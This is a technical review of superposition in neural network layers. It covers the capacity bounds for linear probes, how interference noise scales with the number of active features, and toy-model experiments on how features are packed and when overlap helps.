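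Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few measurements. Here the list is z, the m feature values, and the measurements are the d activations, x = Az, where the columns of A are the feature directions. Garg and colleagues restate a 2006 result due to Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others. With a suitable A, a width d of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover exactly every z that has at most k active features. The decoder, basis pursuit, returns the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce x.

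The proof uses the fact that two lists with k active features each produce the same activations only if A sends their difference to zero, and that difference has at most 2k nonzero entries. Recovery is therefore possible if A roughly preserves the length of every list with at most 2k nonzero entries, a property called restricted isometry. For any one set of 2k features, the probability that a random A fails shrinks exponentially with d. The logarithm of the number of such sets is of order k log(m/k), so a width d of that order is enough to make failure on any of them unlikely. With a tight enough tolerance, restricted isometry also guarantees that basis pursuit finds the right list.

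A linear probe can't adapt to which features are active. Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for one fixed set of probes to read each of m features to within ε, on every input with at most k active features whose values lie between −1 and 1. A width of order k² log m / ε² is enough. At that width, random directions can all overlap by less than ε/k. If each direction serves as its own probe, the other active features shift a reading by less than ε. The width grows with k² because the overlaps must shrink in proportion to 1/k, but they shrink only in proportion to 1/√d in a layer of width d.

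Better directions or probes can't improve on this by much. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed ε, the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k). They look for a probe that responds to at least 2k other features with strength above ε/k. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so activating those features together shifts the reading by more than ε.

The proof that such a probe exists uses a theorem Noga Alon published in 2003, by which a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal. Applying the theorem once to the matrix of products bᵢ · aⱼ gives only one interfering pair, so the proof applies it to every group of m/(4k + 1) features and gets an interfering pair in each. Turán's theorem, a result in graph theory, then implies that there are enough pairs in total for some probe to have 2k of them.

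The same lower bound applies to classifiers that only have to detect whether a feature is present, and to a single ReLU neuron. Detecting a feature is often easier than recovering its value, but the bound is still nearly quadratic in the worst case.

These formulas leave out constants, but the minimum cross-talk gives a concrete limit. With a million features at width 4,096, at least one probe has a root-mean-square response of 0.0156 or more to the other features. Its 33 strongest responses in absolute value must add up to at least 0.51, because otherwise the remaining responses would be too weak to produce that average. Suppose one input activates only those of the 33 features that raise the reading, and another activates only those that lower it. The probe's own feature is absent from both inputs, but the readings differ by at least 0.51, so they can't both be within 0.25 of zero.

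Weakening the probe would reduce this difference, but the probe would then misread its own feature when that feature is present. So no choice of directions and linear probes can read all million features to within 0.25 on every input with up to 34 active features. For classifiers, Borobia and colleagues prove a looser limit with no hidden constant. No classifier can detect every feature when more than 2,048 are active, which is half the number of dimensions at this width.

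### A worked example

Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 features are active and a probe's reading may be wrong by at most 0.25. With random directions, two steps give the width that guarantees this accuracy on every input.

1. Ten features must not shift a reading by more than 0.25, so no overlap may exceed μ = 0.25/10 = 0.025.
2. Such directions exist if m²e^(−dμ²/2) is below 1, which means d > 4 ln(m)/μ² = 4 × 13.8155/0.000625 ≈ 88,400.

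For a random draw to succeed 99 per cent of the time, the width must be about 103,000. The proof works at a width of 88,400, which is more than 21 times 4,096, but this has not been proven to be the minimum. The theorems above do not rule out a million directions at width 4,096 that all overlap by only 0.0156. If such a set existed, ten active features could shift a reading by at most 0.16.

Typical errors are much smaller than the worst case. With random directions at width 4,096, overlaps can reach about 0.12, so the proof only limits the worst error to about 1.2, which is larger than the signal. But the overlaps differ in sign and mostly cancel, so the typical error is about √(k/d), or 0.05. Errors above 0.25, five times the typical size, occur in about 4 readings in 10 million.

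Vompa proves that a width of order k log m is enough if the probes only have to work with high probability on a given input. Hoeffding's inequality gives a numerical width for the example, which the table compares with the other two guarantees.

| Guarantee for k = 10 and m = 1,000,000 | Sufficient width |
|---|---|
| Sparse decoding recovers every input exactly | about 115 times an unstated constant |
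| Linear probes read all features to within 0.25, with 99 per cent probability on a given input | about 6,100 |
| Linear probes read all features to within 0.25 on every input | about 88,400 |

The worst case requires ten active features whose overlaps with the same probe are all unusually large and have the same sign. The 88,400 figure can explain why a probe might fail on a few unlucky inputs. But if the probe fails on a tenth of ordinary texts, a defender has to show that such combinations of features are common.

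### Feature directions can be nearly parallel

None of these guarantees requires the feature directions to be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which they are nearly parallel. A simplified version starts with nearly perpendicular directions c₁ to cₘ and adds two directions, u and v, which are perpendicular to each other and to all the others. The layer writes feature i along aᵢ = cᵢ + 3u, and the feature's probe is bᵢ = cᵢ + 3v.

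Any two feature directions now have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees. Each probe is about 84 degrees away from its own feature's direction. But the interference is unchanged, because every term with u or v is zero and bᵢ · aⱼ therefore equals cᵢ · cⱼ. However, each probe is about 3.2 times as long and picks up more of the residual. Garg and colleagues also prove that this can't happen when all the directions and probes have lengths close to 1. Each probe must then nearly match its feature's direction, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

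High similarity between the directions for "French" and "Belgian news" is therefore not enough to show that one interferes with the other's probe.

### Computing with superposed features

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, and the limits on this are much tighter. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies features that are either present or absent. One of its tasks is to compute m′ new features, each present when two given features are both present, such as "the text is in French and about food".

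The lower bound on neurons comes from counting. If a network computes m′ new features, its weights must encode which pairs of features it combines and in what order it outputs the results. There are at least m′! possible orders, so specifying one takes about m′ log m′ bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n new features. For 4,096 neurons this is about 1.4 million, up to a constant factor, whereas the same width can store around 10¹⁷ features if overlaps of 0.2 are acceptable. The limit still holds if the network makes mistakes on a fixed share of inputs below half.

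Adler and Shavit also design a network that comes close to the limit, using about √m′ log m′ neurons when at most two input features are active. For v active features, the network must be wider by a factor of about v2ᵛ log m, and v2ᵛ alone is 10,240 when v is 10.

Shi and colleagues point out that the limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list of pairs, depending on its weights, rather than one fixed function. It therefore doesn't cap the number of features a probe might find. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) design a layer that makes every pairwise combination of m superposed features readable with roughly √m neurons. This is far more than n²/log n new features, but "every pair" is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify a list. The √m figure also omits powers of log m that can be huge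 in practice. In their simpler construction, whose inputs are not superposed, the width grows as the eighth power of log m, a factor that Shi and colleagues calculate is about 25 billion for a million features.

Computation also limits how much interference is tolerable. Hänni and colleagues prove that even when linear classifiers can separate two features perfectly, the next layer may be unable to make their combination separable, because the gap between "present" and "absent" can be arbitrarily small. They therefore require a linear readout to give each feature's value to within a small error. In Adler and Shavit's network, a linear map followed by a cut-off at one half recovers every feature exactly. Both designs compute with linearly readable features. If a defender claims that a model computes with a feature that interference hides from every linear probe, they are describing a different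 mechanism and have to explain how it works.

### Whether a bound could refute the defence

The bounds imply that if many features are active at once in a layer, linear probes can't read all of them accurately on every input. This partly supports the defence, because anyone who accepts superposition should expect some probes to fail on some inputs. But the bounds don't identify which probes will fail.

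Capacity bounds can't refute the defence, because they give a minimum for the interference in a layer, and the defence fails when there is too little interference. Refuting it requires an upper limit on the interference for a particular probe, such as the number of active features multiplied by the probe's largest overlap. Both quantities have to be measured.

The bounds limit how much interference a defender can attribute to lack of space. Ivanov and colleagues write that, because features share directions, "modifying one inevitably perturbs others", and they cite side effects of steering as an example. At width 4,096, crowding forces an overlap of about 0.0156 on average. Suppose pushing a model one unit towards French shifts its reading of another named feature by 0.5. That shift is 32 times the unavoidable average, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain it. A likelier reason is that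 the features are related, like "kind" and "beautiful" in the test by Kozlowski and colleagues. Ivanov and colleagues call this "structural interference", and call the overlap from packing unrelated features together "incidental".

Nobody knows m for a trained language model. If m is no larger than d, the bounds force no overlap. Above that, raising m from a million to a billion increases the width in the worked example only from about 88,400 to about 132,600, while doubling the number of active features, k, quadruples it. A defender's prediction therefore depends much more on k and on the actual overlaps, which can be larger than the minimum, than on m. Borobia and colleagues found average squared cross-talk between 0.6 and 20 per cent above the minimum in 40 sets of directions from trained language models, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders.

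Borobia and colleagues also give a procedure for layers whose feature directions are all known. For a single feature, it finds the smallest k at which some mixture of inputs with the feature has the same average activation vector as some mixture of inputs without it. From that k onwards, no linear classifier can detect the feature on every input. A defender could calculate this k as a prediction before training any probe, but only with the full list of directions, which in practice means only for small networks that researchers build themselves.

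## How interference should vary with sparsity

A defender can predict the typical size of interference without a full list of feature directions, but can't calculate the interference on one particular probe. The typical size depends mainly on the layer's width and on how many features are active at once. If interference causes a probe's errors, the probe should do worse on inputs with more active features. If the feature is instead encoded nonlinearly, for example by position on a curve, there is no particular reason to expect that pattern.

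### The typical size of the noise

Suppose a layer stores its features along random directions of length 1, and a probe reads one feature along that feature's own direction.

1. As the previous section showed, the overlap between two random directions averages 0 and has a typical size of 1/√d, so its average square is 1/d.
2. Each active feature of strength 1 shifts the reading by its overlap with the probe. The shifts are independent, so their variances add up to k/d for k active features.
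3. The standard deviation of the reading is therefore √(k/d).

When many features are active, the sum of their shifts roughly follows a normal distribution. At width 4,096 with 100 other active features, the standard deviation is √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. The reading averages 0 on texts without the feature and 1 on texts with it, so a cut-off of 0.5 lies 3.2 standard deviations from both averages. A normal variable falls that far from its mean in a given direction 0.07 per cent of the time. On test data in which half the texts are French, a French probe should therefore misclassify about 7 texts in 10,000.

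The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of active features, and for a target feature with half the strength of the others.

| Other active features | Standard deviation | Error rate, target strength 1 | Error rate, target strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% | 5.5% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5.5% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16% | 31% |
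| 1,450 | 0.59 | 20% | 34% |

For interference alone to limit a full-strength feature's probe to 80 per cent accuracy, about 1,450 other features would have to be active, more than a third of the layer's width. For the earlier example of a probe that misclassifies 12 per cent of texts, about 740 would have to be active.

The assumption of random directions matters less than it seems. When m is much larger than d, the total-overlap bound keeps the average squared overlap close to 1/d or above it. If all combinations of features are equally likely, no arrangement can make the average interference much smaller. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) derives a version for any set of unit-length directions. If the k active features are a random sample and their strengths are independent with mean zero, the expected squared interference on a reading is about

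k × (variance of the strengths) × (mean squared overlap)

A measured overlap can replace 1/d in this formula. In the sets of directions that Borobia and colleagues measured, the overlap was at most 20 per cent above the minimum, which would raise the standard deviation by at most about 10 per cent.

Training the probe doesn't change the prediction much either, as long as m is far larger than d. A million random directions spread the noise almost evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, so no direction is much less noisy than the others. With only slightly more features than dimensions, a trained probe can avoid much of the noise, so √(k/d) is an overestimate.

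Worst-case formulas give much less encouraging results. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate that, with a million features and 100 active at once, a nonlinear decoder needs a width of about 920 and a linear one about 20,000. They point out that 4,096, a typical width for a language model, is far below the linear figure. Both numbers leave out unknown constants. The 20,000 is also a worst-case width, like those in the previous section, so falling short of it doesn't excuse frequent errors on ordinary texts.

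### Weak targets, strong neighbours and correlated features

A feature's strength matters more than the number of features around it. If the target has strength s and the others have strength 1, the cut-off moves to s/2, and the error rate depends on k/s². Halving the target's strength therefore has the same effect as quadrupling k. If the target is a quarter as strong as its neighbours, about 90 active features are enough to reduce accuracy to 80 per cent.

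A defender could plausibly explain a poor probe this way, but would need to measure the feature's strength. The gap between the probe's average readings on French and other texts shows how strong the French feature is, and the defender has to compare it with the strengths of other features in the same layer. The defender can't infer that the feature is weak from the probe's poor performance, because predictions must rest on independent measurements.

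Strong active features raise the noise, because its variance is the sum of the squared strengths divided by d. Suppose 99 of the 100 other active features have strength 1 and one has strength 10. The squared strengths add up to 199 instead of 100, the standard deviation rises to 0.22, and the error rate goes from 0.07 to 1.2 per cent. Vompa finds that the strengths sparse autoencoders recover from the language model Qwen3-4B fall off steeply, with a few extreme outliers, so a count of active features could understate the noise. However, if the same strong feature appears in many texts, training can make the probe perpendicular to it with little downside. Strong features would cause a lasting problem only if there were many of them and they changed from text to text.

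If the directions are random, correlations between the other features don't change the typical noise, because even features that always appear together push the reading in unrelated directions. The noise grows when features that occur together also have similar directions, as Prieto and colleagues found for words in their small networks. Suppose the 100 active features come in ten groups of ten, and any two directions within a group overlap by 0.5. The pushes within a group then reinforce one another, which raises the variance from 100/4,096 to 550/4,096, the standard deviation to 0.37 and the error rate to about 9 per cent.

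Interference from a feature that correlates with the target feature can help the probe, as "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". If "Belgian news" usually accompanies "French", its interference harms a probe for "French" on English texts about Belgium.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine these influences in a measure they call effective interference:

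Iᵢⱼ = (overlap of i and j) × (how often both are active) × (average product of their strengths when both are active)

If all strengths are 1, two features that overlap by 0.5 but occur together in one text in 10,000 have an effective interference of 0.00005. Two that overlap by 0.05 but occur together in one text in ten have an effective interference of 0.005, a hundred times more. A defender who points to a large overlap must therefore also show that the features are often active together. The sign of the measure indicates whether their contributions add to or cancel each other in the activation vector, but Costa and Tolooshams caution that it doesn't show whether the interaction helps or harms accuracy.

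### Why variance explained does not improve with sparsity

Researchers often report a regression probe's R², the share of a feature's variance that the probe explains. The capacity limit from the previous section means that, for independent features of equal variance, linear probes explain at most d/m of the variance on average, no matter how rare the features are.

To see why, suppose each feature is active with probability p and has strength 1. Its variance is p(1 − p). The other m − 1 features have the same variance, and each contributes 1/d of it to the reading on average. The share of the reading's variance that comes from the target is

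p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p) + (m − 1)p(1 − p)/d] = 1 / [1 + (m − 1)/d]

The factor p(1 − p) cancels because making features rarer reduces the interference and the variance to be explained in the same proportion. Shi and colleagues prove that choosing better directions or probes can't do better than d/m.

The same probe does score better on other measures as sparsity increases. The next table uses 1,000,000 features at width 4,096. "Ranking" is the chance that a random text with the feature gets a higher reading than a random text without it. The error rate is for balanced data. The last column assumes a cut-off of 0.5 and texts in their natural proportions.

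| p | Average number active | R² | Ranking | Error rate | Flagged texts that have the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 10 | 0.4% | almost 100% | below 0.0001% | almost all |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.4% | 99.9997% | 0.07% | about 1 in 8 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.4% | 92% | 16% | about 1 in 190 |

In the middle row, a probe that explains less than half a per cent of the variance ranks texts almost perfectly. The feature is absent from 9,999 texts in 10,000, so small errors on those texts together outweigh the error on the one text where it is present. The best regression reduces these small errors by shrinking every prediction towards the average. In the evenly spread arrangement that Shi and colleagues analyse, the best probe is the feature's own direction multiplied by d/m. It outputs about 0.004 when the feature is present, which is useless as an estimate of the value 1 but doesn't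 prevent accurate ranking.

The one-in-eight figure also comes from the feature's rarity. Among 10 million texts, 1,000 have the feature and the probe flags nearly all of them, but a false alarm rate of 0.07 per cent produces nearly 7,000 wrong flags. The probe makes more mistakes than a constant guess of "absent", which is wrong in only 0.01 per cent of texts. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 makes about 95 per cent of the flags correct, though the probe then misses about 3 per cent of the texts with the feature.

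This problem is much smaller for common features and for features tested on balanced data. With 100 other features active on average, a probe explains about 4 per cent of the variance of a feature that occurs in one text in 1,000, 79 per cent for one that occurs in one text in ten, and 91 per cent on balanced data.

A low R² for a rare feature is therefore not evidence against linear representation. But if the probe also ranks texts badly, interference from 100 active features can't explain the poor ranking, because it would barely affect the order.

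### Two features on one axis

The earlier example of two features stored as opposite directions in one dimension, so that x = z₁ − z₂, shows the same split between metrics. If each feature is present independently with probability p, it has variance v = p(1 − p), so x has variance 2v, and the covariance between z₁ and x is v. The best linear prediction of z₁ from x explains the squared correlation,

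v² / (v × 2v) = 1/2

which is d/m for one dimension and two features. The value of p cancels again.

A ReLU readout is wrong about z₁ only when both features are present and x is 0. This happens with probability p², and the squared error is then 1. The share of variance explained is

1 − p² / [p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p)

and it approaches 1 as p shrinks.

| p | R², best linear probe | R², ReLU readout | Balanced error, linear probe with a cut-off of 0.5 |
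|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 89% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 99% | 0.5% |

The last column shows that detecting a feature is again easier than recovering its value. When only feature 2 is present, x is −1, and a straight line that gives the right answer at 1 and 0 gives −1 instead of 0. Shi and colleagues calculate that when p is below one half, storing both features this way leaves a smaller total error than storing one and always outputting zero for the other.

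If interference of this kind explains a poor regression score, a readout with one simple nonlinearity should do much better than the linear one, and the gap between them should widen on data where the features are rarer. If both readouts miss a feature equally often, the misses need another explanation.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

The √(k/d) formula describes a single probe, whereas Vompa's guarantee, the source of the k log m width in the previous section, covers all m features at once. He assumes that the directions are random, independent and of length 1, that the active set is fixed in advance, and that the strengths lie between −1 and 1 and don't depend on the directions. Without other noise, every reading is then accurate to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the width satisfies

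d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The proof bounds the chance that one reading goes wrong by 2e^(−dε²/2k) and multiplies by the number of features. With a million features, an error tolerance ε of 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, a width d of 4,096 is enough for up to k = 26 active features, while 100 active features require a width of about 15,300.

The guarantee is stricter than the low error rate at width 4,096, because it requires every one of a million readings to be right. At that width the error rate is 0.07 per cent, so on each text nearly 700 absent features read above 0.5, alongside about 100 that are present. This is a problem for a method that tries to list every active feature, whereas a researcher with one probe for French can ignore the other readings.

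For any given set of active features, the guarantee holds in at least 99 per cent of random layouts of the feature directions. A real network has one layout and many inputs, so it is more useful to know how often a single layout fails across inputs. Averaging over layouts and inputs shows that at least 90 per cent of layouts fail on at most 10 per cent of inputs. A particular layout could still fail often, and the theorem does not ensure that training produces a layout as good as a random one.

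Any further noise in the activations uses up part of the error tolerance. Vompa shows that the permitted size of this noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log m), and that its variance adds to the variance from interference. A layer with strong interference therefore has less room for noise from other sources.

Vompa checked the formula by simulation, with 2 to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 total features and widths from 64 to 512. He ran 40,000 trials for each combination and compared failure rates only where at least 100 trials had failed. A refined version of the estimate, which uses the normal distribution, came closer to the observed failure rate as failures became rarer. The simulations confirm the mathematics where its assumptions hold, but they don't show that the assumptions hold in language models. Vompa calls the connection to language models "speculative".

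Vompa's experiments on trained networks bear on the question indirectly. A standard sparse autoencoder reads all its features in one nearly linear step, so interference should limit it. A decoder that finds features one at a time, subtracting each before looking for the next, can remove some of that interference. Vompa replaced the activations of one layer of Qwen3-4B with each autoencoder's reconstruction. The one-step version raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100, while the 32-step subtracting version raised it by only 0.041. This fits the interference account, but another multi-step decoder, which adjusts all the features together, raised the loss by 0.098 after 4 steps and 0.132 after 16, even though removing interference should have helped there too. All the autoencoders were also limited to 32 active features, so the comparison can't show how errors change with k.

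### A test that varies the number of active features

A direct test holds the concept and the layer fixed, and compares texts that differ in how many other features are active.

1. Train one probe for the concept on natural texts that cover the whole range of k. Barin-Pacela and colleagues warn that a linear probe can be perfect on the combinations of features in its training data and fail on new ones. A probe trained only on simple texts could fail on busy ones for that reason.
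2. Sort new texts into groups by k. Keep the length of the texts and the share that contain the concept the same in every group.
3. Measure the average squared overlap between the probe and the other feature directions, and the strengths of the features. Use them to write down a predicted error for every group before looking at any errors.
4. Compare the prediction with the probe's error and with the spread of its readings on texts that lack the concept.

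Many networks rescale each activation vector to a fixed length. On texts that activate many concepts, this shrinks the signal for each concept instead of increasing the noise, so researchers should measure the spread of the readings relative to the gap between the average readings with and without the concept.

At width 4,096, with features of equal strength, the predicted error rates are 0.0003 per cent for 50 active features, 0.07 per cent for 100, 1.2 per cent for 200 and 5.5 per cent for 400. A probe with a 12 per cent error rate in all four groups would refute the claim that these features cause its errors. A probe that does best on the texts with the most active features would also refute it, unless the defender had predicted helpful correlations beforehand.

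The variance of the readings allows a finer test, because interference should make it rise linearly with k, the number of active features, at a slope of 1/4,096. Suppose the variance is 0.20 at 100 active features, 0.22 at 200 and 0.27 at 400. The slope matches the prediction, but extending the line back to zero active features leaves a variance of about 0.18. Interference from the counted features would then explain about an eighth of the variance at 100 active features and a little over a third at 400. The rest would have to come from something that doesn't change with k, which could include a nonlinear encoding.

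A defender could answer that the count missed some features. If it missed the same number on every text, it would have to be missing about 720 to produce a variance of 0.18. If it missed a fixed proportion, the measured slope would be too steep, but the line would still pass through zero. Researchers could check either explanation by counting features in a different way.

A rising curve is weaker evidence for interference than a flat curve is against it, because texts with more active features may be harder to classify for other reasons, such as mixing two languages. The size of the slope is better evidence than its direction, since there is no reason to expect other causes to produce a slope of 1/4,096. Comparing the linear probe with a sparse decoder would also help. If interference is responsible, a decoder that searches for the active features should beat the probe by a growing margin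 as k rises, until k is too large for either to work.

### Counting the active features

Researchers can estimate k by counting the active directions of a sparse autoencoder, but the count depends on how they set up the autoencoder. Some designs keep a fixed number of directions on every input, as Vompa's did with 32, so they can't show any variation in k. Others let the number vary but fix its average. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tests incorrect settings of that average on artificial data, where the true average is known, and concludes that they cause the autoencoder to learn incorrect features. In a language model, researchers can't check the setting directly.

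The autoencoder's design also affects the overlaps used in the prediction. Costa and Tolooshams show that when a simple autoencoder uses the same unit-length directions for reading and writing features and has no constant term, training pushes the directions of features that are active together towards being perpendicular. Such an autoencoder could understate the interference in the network. In their experiments on the small language model Pythia-160M, designs with fewer restrictions kept more overlap between features that reinforce each other. A defender who uses autoencoders for the prediction should therefore try several designs, and abandon the prediction if the results conflict.

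k varies naturally with position in a text, but different proxies for it show opposite trends. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that the number of concepts increases as a text goes on, and points out that standard sparse autoencoders assume the same distribution of counts at every position. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) finds the reverse for neurons. In a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained to keep most neurons at zero, the number of non-zero neurons was highest at the first few words and then fell exponentially. Both findings may be right, because one feature can involve many neurons. But a defender who used neuron counts as k would predict that probes improve along a text, and one who used concept counts would predict that they get worse.

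A layer also stores features that the network has computed, and these count towards k even if no reader would list them. The construction by Hänni and colleagues represents every pair of input features, so m active inputs produce about m²/2 active pairs. With 100 active inputs there are 4,950 active pairs, and using that number as k in √(k/d) gives a standard deviation of 1.1, which is larger than the signal. Real networks probably compute far fewer combinations, but the number of topics in a text could still greatly understate k.

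A researcher could also predict the noise without counting features. If the feature directions are close to random, the squared length of an activation vector is roughly the sum of the squared strengths of its active features, and that sum determines the noise. The researcher could subtract the average activation vector, measure the squared length of what remains, and divide by d to predict the variance of a reading. However, anything that scatters activations evenly across the dimensions would produce the same noise, so a match would show that the layer is crowded but not that it contains a sum of feature directions.

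No published study appears to have run the full test on a language model. Vompa varied k in simulations, Costa and Tolooshams measured interference between an autoencoder's features but not a probe's error, and *Superposition Without Interference?* compares sets of directions with different average overlaps. Researchers can only set k directly, and know every feature that contributes to it, in networks they build themselves.

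## Controlled experiments where the features are known

When researchers train a small network on inputs whose features they chose, they can calculate the interference on each input. They can also remove it, usually by widening the layer, and check whether the failure goes away.

### How small networks pack features together

Elhage and colleagues built the best-known of these networks in 2022. The input is a list z of m feature values. Each value is 0 with probability 1 − p, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into d activations, x = Wz, so column i of W is the direction of feature i. The network then uses the same matrix to rebuild the list:

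output = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The product Wᵀx contains the dot product of x with each feature direction, and b holds one constant per feature. Training reduces the squared error of the output, with each feature's error weighted by its importance, which the researchers choose.

Without the ReLU, the network stores the d most important features along perpendicular directions and ignores the rest, no matter how rare the features are. With the ReLU, the result depends on p. When all 20 features in a 5-dimensional network were always active, the network again stored only the five most important, along perpendicular directions. As the features became rarer, the network stored more of them. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, initially in pairs with opposite directions, and the more important ones followed.

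An example with five equally important features in two dimensions shows what the ReLU contributes. At p = 0.05, about 20 per cent of inputs have one active feature and only 2 per cent have more. The trained directions form a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. If each direction has a length of about 1.2, each constant is −0.45, and only feature 1 is active, with value 1, then the dot products are 1.45 for feature 1, 0.45 for its two neighbours and −1.17 for the other two. Adding the constants gives 1, 0 and −1.62, and the ReLU replaces the negative numbers with 0, so the output equals the input.

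If features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, the same network outputs 0 for both and 0.45 for feature 2, which is inactive but whose direction lies between theirs. Such inputs are too rare for training to move the features out of the pentagon arrangement. By the capacity argument, a linear probe explains only two fifths of each feature's variance.

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many values of p. For each feature, they calculated the fraction of a dimension it received, which Scherlis and colleagues call capacity. The fractions clustered at a few values, which correspond to geometric arrangements.

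| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Each group lies in its own subspace. An interference defence is easy to check in such a network, because the best linear probe should explain a share of the variance that matches one of the fractions in the table.

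Some features get no direction. When the researchers made one feature of the pentagon rarer than the others, the other directions moved closer to it. Past a certain point, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped storing the rare feature. They found similarly abrupt switches with two features in one dimension, where the network either ignored one feature or stored both in opposite directions. A probe for an ignored feature fails because the layer doesn't store that feature, so interference doesn't explain the failure, even if the layer is crowded.

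Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. Redwood's group found that the boundaries between storing, sharing and ignoring a feature looked quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly and found an arrangement the original analysis had left out, in which two features that are both common and important can end up with nearly the same direction. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to occur in real networks but were much less sure about the geometry, which they thought might be partly a quirk of their model.

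A later variation suggests that the training objective matters as much as sparsity. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein removed the ReLU and scored the network on only one target feature per input. Other features could also be active, but at no more than a tenth of the target's maximum strength. With 100 features in two dimensions, 31 received the highest output when they were the target. More than 50 did when the other features were active less often.

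Commenters objected that ignoring the other outputs makes the task much easier, because a network also has to avoid false positives for absent features. The objection is fair if later layers read every feature separately. If they only need the strongest feature, a layer can tolerate far more interference than the original experiment suggests. How much interference a network can tolerate therefore depends on what training rewards, which researchers know much less precisely for a language model's middle layers than for a toy network.

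### Interference that helps

Most of these experiments used independent features, but Elhage and colleagues also tried features that occur together. The networks stored these features in perpendicular directions when they had enough room, placed them side by side when they had less, and merged them into one direction when they had less still.

Prieto and colleagues replaced the invented features with real words. Each input recorded which of 10,000 frequent words occurred in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia, and they trained on about 1.6 million such inputs. They used the same tied ReLU autoencoder, with widths such as 200, 800 and 1,000. They still knew the features exactly, but the correlations came from real text.

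A two-word example shows how overlap can help. Suppose two words always occur together and the layer has one dimension. Give both words the direction 0.71, so that the overlap of each with itself and with the other is 0.5. The reading for word 1 is then

0.5 z₁ + 0.5 z₂

which equals 1 when both words are present and 0 when both are absent. Half of the correct reading is interference, and removing it would make the reading wrong.

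Prieto and colleagues prove a general version for networks without the ReLU. If the data vary in at most d independent ways, the best network reconstructs every input perfectly, and the interference on each feature is a fixed proportion of that feature's own value, with both measured relative to their averages. Real text meets this condition only approximately, so some harmful interference remains.

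If word 2 appears alone, the reading for word 1 is 0.5 instead of 0. The ReLU can remove this error. With both directions lengthened to 1 and a constant of −1, the output is 1 when both words are present and 0 when only one is. The network no longer gives a positive reading for an absent word, but it now also outputs 0 for word 1 when word 1 appears alone.

The trained network shows much the same pattern for the word "Beatles". On real passages, it explains more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames. When the input contains only one of these words, it explains almost none. Interference from the other words made the output more accurate in 81 per cent of the test passages containing "Beatles".

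If interference is only noise, a probe should read a feature best when nothing else is active. The probe for "Beatles" does better when other features are active, so a count of active features can't predict the error. Anyone who uses interference to defend a linear representation claim needs to know the overlaps and correlations between features, and has to predict the sign of the interference as well as its size.

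The networks were pushed towards helpful overlap by a narrow layer and by weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. That sum must be about m to store m features with unit-length directions and filter the interference with the ReLU, but only d to share the main patterns of variation. At width 200 the words formed clear clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened at width 800 but returned when the researchers added weight decay. Developers commonly use weight decay to train language models, so helpful overlap could be common there too.

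Helpful overlap also lets linear probes beat the d/m limit on average variance explained, which applies to independent features of equal variance. For the twelve months, a linear decoder explained 98 per cent of the variance, although no two month directions were perpendicular. Most words did worse. Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if a decoder explained at least half of its variance. By this standard, in a network of width 800, 522 of the most frequent words were linearly recoverable, and 4,073 others were recoverable only with a nonlinear decoder. The interference defence is correct for those 4,073 words, because the network represents them linearly by construction even though a linear probe scores badly on them.

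A sensible direction for a feature doesn't show that the layer stores the feature well. Words for which the network explained less than 30 per cent of the variance still fell into meaningful clusters. A rare medical term can sit among other medical terms because the network represents "medicine", even if the layer holds little information about the term itself. A defender who points to a plausible direction after a failed probe may have found only the wider topic.

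### Two kinds of circle

The month directions in these networks form a circle in calendar order. Similar circles exist in language models, and some researchers have treated them as evidence against linear representation. Prieto and colleagues identify two ways a circle can arise without nonlinear encoding.

The circle of months comes from correlations. January shares passages with December and February more often than with August. The twelve rows of raw word data for the months already form a circle when projected onto their two main directions of variation, and the network reproduces that circle. Each month still has its own direction, and a linear decoder reads it accurately. "Christmas" and "summer" lie near the months they occur with, and if a passage mentions every month, the months' effects on "Christmas" almost cancel.

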